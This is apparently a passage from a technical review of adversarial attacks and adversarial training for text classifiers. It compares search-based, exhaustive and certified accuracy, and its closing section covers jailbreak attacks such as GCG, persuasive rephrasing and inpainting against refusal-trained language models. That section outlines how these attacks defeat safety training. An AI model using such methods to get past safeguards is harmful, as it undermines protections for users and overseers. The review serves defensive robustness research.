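| LSTM, trained with ARC | delete, replace | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| LSTM, trained with ARC | duplicate, replace | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 6.0 | 8.6 |

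For the ordinary LSTMs, the loose proof accounts for 96% of the bracket's width in the first row and 86% in the second. The bracket's midpoint is therefore far too low an estimate. In the first row, it is about 38%, while exhaustive accuracy is 68.9%. Accuracy under attack is the better estimate for these models, but it can still be more than 20 points too high, as in the third row.

The contrast is even starker for word substitutions alone. A network trained with a different defence, ASCC, classified 80.8% of IMDB reviews correctly under every choice of up to two synonym substitutions, but ARC certified none of them. The interval-trained network of Jia and colleagues classified 68.3% correctly under the same substitutions, and ARC certified 64.8% of all reviews.

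The proof gap also depends on the proof method. Zhang and colleagues ran ARC and an older program, POPQORN, on the same ordinary network and the first 100 SST-2 sentences, with up to three synonyms. ARC certified 5% of the sentences and POPQORN certified 28%. On a network trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN certified 22%, but POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC 0.17 seconds.

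Both gaps widen as the attacker gains more edits. For one LSTM trained with ARC, the results were:

| Duplications and synonyms allowed, each | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 68.9% | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 67.9% | not computed | 45.0% |
| 5 | 67.6% | not computed | 41.7% |

When the attacker's limit rose from one to three changes of each kind, the search gap grew from 3.9 to 7.0 points and the proof gap from 3.6 to 12.4. The enumerated rows also narrow the possible range of exhaustive accuracy in later rows. An attacker allowed five changes of each kind can still reach every text reachable with three, so exhaustive accuracy in the last row is at most 61.9%. It therefore lies between 41.7% and 61.9%, and HotFlip's 67.6% is at least 5.7 points too high.

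The same approach can give upper and lower bounds on the number of edits instead of the accuracy. A text's certified radius is the number of edits up to which a proof guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that TextVerifier (Sun and Ruan, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds on this radius for word substitutions, but that these bounds are only probabilistic.

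### Certificates since 2025

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, certifies texts against a limited number of character insertions, deletions and replacements (the Levenshtein distance). It needs one run of the network per text. It uses a bound *G* on how much one edit can change the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. A text with margin *g* therefore keeps its label for at least ⌊*g*/*G*⌋ edits. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can't change the label.

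To find *G*, they bound how much each layer can magnify a difference between two texts and multiply the bounds together. Training rescales every layer so that its bound is 1. They compared the certificate with an attack called Charmer and, for a single edit, with enumeration, which took up to 33,742 texts per input on SST-2 and up to 85,686 on AG's News. The table shows the version of each network with the highest ordinary accuracy:

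| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Charmer, 1 edit | Exhaustive, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | Charmer, 2 edits | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 70.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 100% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 76.0% | 68.7% |

With one edit, Charmer comes within 0.2 points of the true worst case for every network tested, so the proof accounts for almost all of the bracket's width. One edit is an easy test for a search because there are no combinations of edits to try. With two edits, the brackets widen to as much as 54 points, and nobody has computed the true worst case. The narrow Fake-News brackets are based on only 50 texts.

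An adapted version of interval bound propagation gave better certificates than LipsLev on IMDB and worse ones on AG's News. It was too slow to be a good choice on either dataset, because it has to process every text one edit away from the input separately. On AG's News, it took 31.5 seconds per input, compared with 29.1 seconds for enumeration, which gives the exact answer, and about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev.

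LipsLev also greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered texts. In a separate test on SST-2, a network of this kind reached 87.2% with ordinary training, but no texts were certified. The constrained version reached 66.6%, while always giving the same label would have scored 55.7%.

The method covers only convolutional networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending it to transformers. Tokenizers merge characters into longer units, so one edit can change several inputs. Transformers that read single characters do poorly on such tasks. And standard attention has no finite limit on how much it can magnify a difference between inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), a tutorial on this family of certificates, still described the method as a first step for language.

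Other recent certificates do apply to transformers, but they guarantee something different. *WARP* (2026) repairs a transformer's errors on chosen texts by adjusting the weights of an inner layer, then proves that the repair holds as long as the vector entering that layer moves less than a certain distance. To convert that distance into a number of words, an evaluator would also need to know how far a substitution can move the vector.

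*CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models against a number of changed words. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a text and chooses the label by vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single run of the original model, and it normally holds with high probability rather than certainty. Smoothing can certify more texts than interval methods can. In the LSTM experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an earlier smoothing method, SAFER, certified 86.7% of IMDB reviews against two synonyms, compared with 79.6% for the interval method ARC. SAFER needed thousands of random samples per text. The two figures don't form a common lower bound because they describe different classifiers and different kinds of guarantee.

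The exact results for unmodified transformers come from enumerating every allowed combination of a few word substitutions. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested BERT this way with up to four substitutions on short sentences and three on IMDB.

### When several searches agree

Without enumeration or a tight certificate, evaluators often run several searches and take similar results as a sign that the searches missed few successful attacks. For example, Yoo and colleagues found that beam search, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm each succeeded on 21.8% of film-review sentences against BERT with word-vector substitutes. That could be the true maximum, but the agreement doesn't prove it.

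All three searches use the same score to decide which texts to pursue, so they can fail on the same inputs. If the label changes only when two particular substitutions appear together, and neither raises the score alone, each search has to find the pair by luck. A text with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has 12,160 possible pairs. Counting an attack as successful if any of the three searches succeeds gives a lower upper bound on accuracy under exhaustive search, but the true accuracy may be lower still.

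Similarly, a defence for language-model prompts may resist a fixed set of known attacks and still fail against a stronger search.

A single search can give stable results and still miss the worst case. In the LSTM experiment with one to five changes of each kind, accuracy under HotFlip fell by only 0.3 points at the last step, even though it was at least 5.7 points above the true worst-case accuracy.

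An evaluator can measure the shortfall directly on short texts by enumerating every version of the shortest sentences in a test set and recording which vulnerable sentences greedy, beam, local and swarm search each miss. Repeating the comparison with more words or more substitutes, until enumeration becomes too slow, would show how the number of misses grows up to that size.

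## Does a stronger search during training give a more robust classifier?

A stronger search helps, mainly on long texts and when the attacks continue as the model learns. In the most direct comparison, on IMDB reviews, replacing TextFooler's word ranking with a stronger search during training raised accuracy under attack from 67.4% to 78.9%, but training took almost five times as long. On short sentences, the stronger search added only about one point. Testing a retrained model only with the attack that supplied its training texts overstates the improvement.

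### Training on the worst text

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its loss on the training texts. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

Here *S*(*x*) is the search space of text *x*, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the loss. For most texts the maximum is too hard to compute, so training uses the loss on a text found by a heuristic search. That loss can't exceed the true maximum, so the training loss is too low by the difference between the two. Training with interval bounds overestimates the maximum loss instead, because it minimises an upper bound on it.

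In the three-word example, greedy search ends at A+B+P, which scores 2. Training on that text lowers the weights of features *a* and *b*. If both fall from 1 to 0.8, greedy search still starts with P and now ends at 1.6, so the training loss falls. But A+B+Q still scores 3.1 and flips the prediction. Training on A+B+Q would lower the weight of *c* as well. Reducing it from 1.5 to 1.3 would bring the highest score down to 2.9, so no substitution would flip the prediction.

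A model can therefore become robust to one search but remain vulnerable to others. The HotFlip-trained network, for example, kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but 25.8% under enumeration.

### What the search costs

The number of extra queries is the queries per text, times the number of texts attacked in each epoch (one pass through the training set), times the number of epochs. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT on 20,000 IMDB reviews for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. With that schedule and a model that processes a thousand texts per second, the queries alone would take:

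| Search | Queries per text | Attacking every review | Attacking 20% per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | 200 | 12 million queries, 3.3 hours | 2.4 million queries, 40 minutes |
| Particle swarm | 20,000 | 1.2 billion queries, 14 days | 240 million queries, 2.8 days |

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, a fast attack for use during training. It ranks words by gradient, tries near-synonyms from a stored list, and checks similarity with a smaller language model than TextFooler uses. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268. Changing only TextFooler's word ranking to the gradient method cut its time to 8,760 seconds.

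They also save time by generating the adversarial texts before each epoch instead of before each weight update, and by aiming for only 20% as many adversarial texts as original ones. On IMDB, higher percentages did not make BERT more robust.

Each adversarial example takes more attacks to produce as the model improves, because the program discards failed attacks and tries other texts. A2T succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews before adversarial training and 12.7% afterwards. At a 12.7% success rate, producing 4,000 adversarial reviews would take about 31,500 attacks, more than one for every review in the training set.

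### Examples generated once

The schedule that takes the least computation attacks a finished model once, adds the resulting texts to the training set with their correct labels, and retrains. Lei and colleagues did this with a random 20% of their training data, using an attack that paraphrases whole sentences as well as words. On Yelp, their convolutional network's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 44.4% under attack and from 93.6% to 94.9% on unaltered reviews. The attack therefore flipped 53% of the reviews the network had classified correctly, down from 75%. The same network's accuracy under attack improved much less on news articles (from 35.4% to 40.0%) and emails (from 48.6% to 54.2%).

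The retrained networks were tested with the same attack used to retrain them, so some of the gain may be specific to that attack. The experiment also didn't include a network retrained on random paraphrases for comparison, so it can't show how much the search contributed.

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the search. They retrained one copy of a classifier on examples from PWWS and another on examples from local search, then attacked both copies with both searches. The substitutes were the same throughout. On IMDB, the attack success rates were:

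| Search used for testing | Before retraining | After PWWS examples | After local-search examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 82.8% | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Local search | 85.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% |

Training on examples from the stronger search protected better against both attacks, but only by 1.3 and 2.0 points. Liu and colleagues do not report repeating the retraining, so chance may explain part of these differences. They say the attacked model was BERT, but the starting rates exactly match those they report elsewhere for a convolutional network.

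In the first column of retrained results, training on PWWS examples lowered PWWS's success rate by 7.4 points but local search's by only 5.5. Testing only with PWWS, the attack used in training, would therefore have overstated the improvement by about a third.

In a second experiment, they added 553 adversarial sentences, equal to 8% of the original training set, to an LSTM's SST-2 training data. Adding sentences generated by local search lowered the success rates of both particle swarm and local search attacks by only two to three points, and both still succeeded on more than 90% of sentences.

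### Attacking the model while it learns

Adversarial examples generated only once go out of date because retraining changes which texts fool the model. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) compares this offline schedule with an online one that attacks the current model at every training step. Each online batch is half original texts and half adversarial ones.

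Ivgi and Berant also introduced a stronger search, a form of best-first search. It keeps a list of the texts it has tried and always extends the highest-scoring one not yet extended, so it can return to an earlier text when a promising path fails. In the three-word example, plain best-first search would work through all the texts containing P, which each score 2, then go back to Q and reach A+B+Q. To save queries on longer texts, their version first masks each word to find promising positions, then tests substitutes only there.

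All the methods used the same substitutes and could change at most 10% of the words. The searches had 1,000 queries per text during training. For testing, Ivgi and Berant ran both TextFooler and best-first search with 2,000 queries each, and counted a text as robust only if both failed. They used BERT for IMDB and SST-2, and a larger transformer for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The results are averages over three runs:

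| Added training texts | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB | Slowdown on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| 1 random text per example | 83.5% | 52.2% | 50.3% | 1.5 |
| 12 random texts per example | 84.2% | 63.0% | 60.1% | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 56 |
| Best-first, offline | 84.6% | 62.3% | 54.3% | 60 |
| Worst of 1,000 random texts, online | 84.9% | 66.0% | 68.5% | 249 |
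| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 65.3% | 67.4% | 58 |
| Best-first, online | 85.3% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 271 |

On IMDB, running TextFooler online instead of offline added 18.4 points with almost no extra computation. Replacing TextFooler with best-first search added only 5.3 points offline but 11.5 online, so each change helped more when combined with the other.

Best-first search also took much longer than TextFooler, so its gain could have come from the extra computation rather than from the search itself. However, the online random method had the same limit of 1,000 queries and a similar slowdown, and it reached only 68.5% on IMDB. Guiding the search therefore added about 10 points on that dataset.

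On SST-2, the advantage over random sampling was 0.4 points. A typical SST-2 sentence had only about 28 permitted versions, so 1,000 random samples would almost certainly include the worst one.

When each method adds one text per example, best-first search beats random sampling by 10.1 points on BoolQ and 4.0 on IMDB. Ivgi and Berant still conclude that offline attacks are a poor choice, because adding 12 random texts per example works about as well as adding one text from an offline attack, or better, and takes less computation. Random texts take almost no computation to generate, so a developer can add many of them.

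FreeLB, a gradient method that perturbs the word vectors directly instead of searching for real texts, was even faster. On IMDB, it reached 62.5%, better than every offline method in the table, with a slowdown of only 1.8. On BoolQ, it reached 55.8%, well below the offline attacks.

### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

Ivgi and Berant also tested each IMDB model against four attacks separately. The genetic attack played no part in training any of them. The table gives accuracy under each attack:

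| Training | Random | TextFooler | Genetic | Best-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 54.1% | 49.9% |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7% | 77.5% | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| Random, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 68.5% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Best-first, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% | 79.0% |

Offline training with TextFooler raised accuracy by 7.3 points under TextFooler but by only 2.6 under best-first search, and it made the model more vulnerable to random substitutions. A model trained online with TextFooler and one trained online with best-first search look equally robust when attacked with TextFooler. Under the genetic attack, the model trained with best-first search is 8.2 points more accurate, which shows that the benefit of the stronger search extends to an attack not used in training.

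A stronger search can also find more texts whose meaning has changed, and training on those teaches the model wrong labels. Ivgi and Berant asked graduate students to label samples of the altered texts. On BoolQ, the students correctly labeled 91.5% of the randomly altered texts but only 83.5% of those from best-first search. On IMDB, the figures were 98% and 96%.

Yoo and Qi note that most earlier studies tested adversarially trained models only against the attack used in training. They tested theirs against four others. For BERT trained with A2T, the attack success rates before and after adversarial training were:

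| Attack | IMDB | Film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7% | 20.9 → 13.2% | 25.4 → 11.5% | 53.3 → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0% | 91.6 → 90.6% | 55.9 → 57.9% | 97.5 → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7% | 52.6 → 51.5% | 37.8 → 34.4% | 76.7 → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9% | 82.1 → 80.4% | 67.9 → 65.4% | 98.5 → 97.5% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 → 16.5% | 81.6 → 73.2% | 40.3 → 26.4% | 92.1 → 89.1% |

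Training with A2T, which takes little compute, gave substantial protection on IMDB, but on film-review sentences and SNLI it gave very little against attacks other than A2T itself. A2T's weak search may be one reason. Another may be that the other attacks use different substitutes or looser constraints, so they reach texts that no search of A2T's space could have found.

Some of the gain against A2T doesn't depend on a search. Adding reviews machine-translated into German and back to the training data lowered A2T's success rate on IMDB from 42.9% to 33.1%.

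Testing on old adversarial texts is even more misleading. The A2T-trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled the ordinary BERT. When TextFooler attacked the new model directly, it still succeeded on 66.0% of reviews.

### Larger classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports on training text classifiers with up to 11.6 billion parameters against attacks that add a short string of tokens to the input. The search space differs from that of word substitution, but the comparison between weak and strong searches is similar. The strong attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, tests them and keeps the best. The weak attack tries random strings. In each round, the program attacks the current model and adds 200 examples to a growing pool.

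Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack based on beam search. Training on random strings, which are a weaker attack than GCG, gave much less protection against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models little. When GCG put its string at the start of the text instead of the end, models of all sizes failed to stay reliably robust.

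More computation helped both attackers and defenders. At any given model size, the attack success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation, but the attackers' advantage was smaller against larger models.

### Language models that refuse harmful requests

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests. In this setting the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so there is no fixed list of permitted texts and no accuracy under exhaustive search to compare with.

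*MixAT* (2025) gives a clear example of training against one search. R2D2, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr trained on GCG prompts, resisted GCG on all 40 test requests, but an attack that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded on 65% of them. The paper's own method trains on such rephrasings and also perturbs their word vectors. After this training, at least one of seven attacks succeeded on 25% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original model raised this to 52.5%, which is consistent with the advantage of online training for classifiers.

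Adding the stronger discrete search lowered the 25% (ten requests) to 15% (six requests). GCG ran on only a tenth of the training samples, for 100 steps each, but training time rose from 1 hour 40 minutes to 12 hours 50 minutes.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) retested this GCG variant on 100 other requests. They used an attack called inpainting, in which a second language model starts from a harmful answer and fills in prompts likely to lead to it. Inpainting succeeded on 77% of requests, while no other attack in the test exceeded 4%.

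They distinguish two sources of error. The search may miss the worst variation of a training prompt, or the training prompts may cover too few ways of asking. A stronger search reduces only the first. Their method uses inpainting to generate varied prompts and then perturbs the word vectors during training. After training with both, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests. After training without the perturbations, the inpainting attack succeeded on only 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded on 88%.

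The comparison favours the method trained on inpainting prompts, because inpainting is also the only attack on which it beats the GCG variant by a wide margin. The other four attacks succeeded 0% to 8% of the time against this method and 1% to 4% of the time against the GCG variant. An attack that neither method used in training would better test whether the wider coverage carries over to new attacks.
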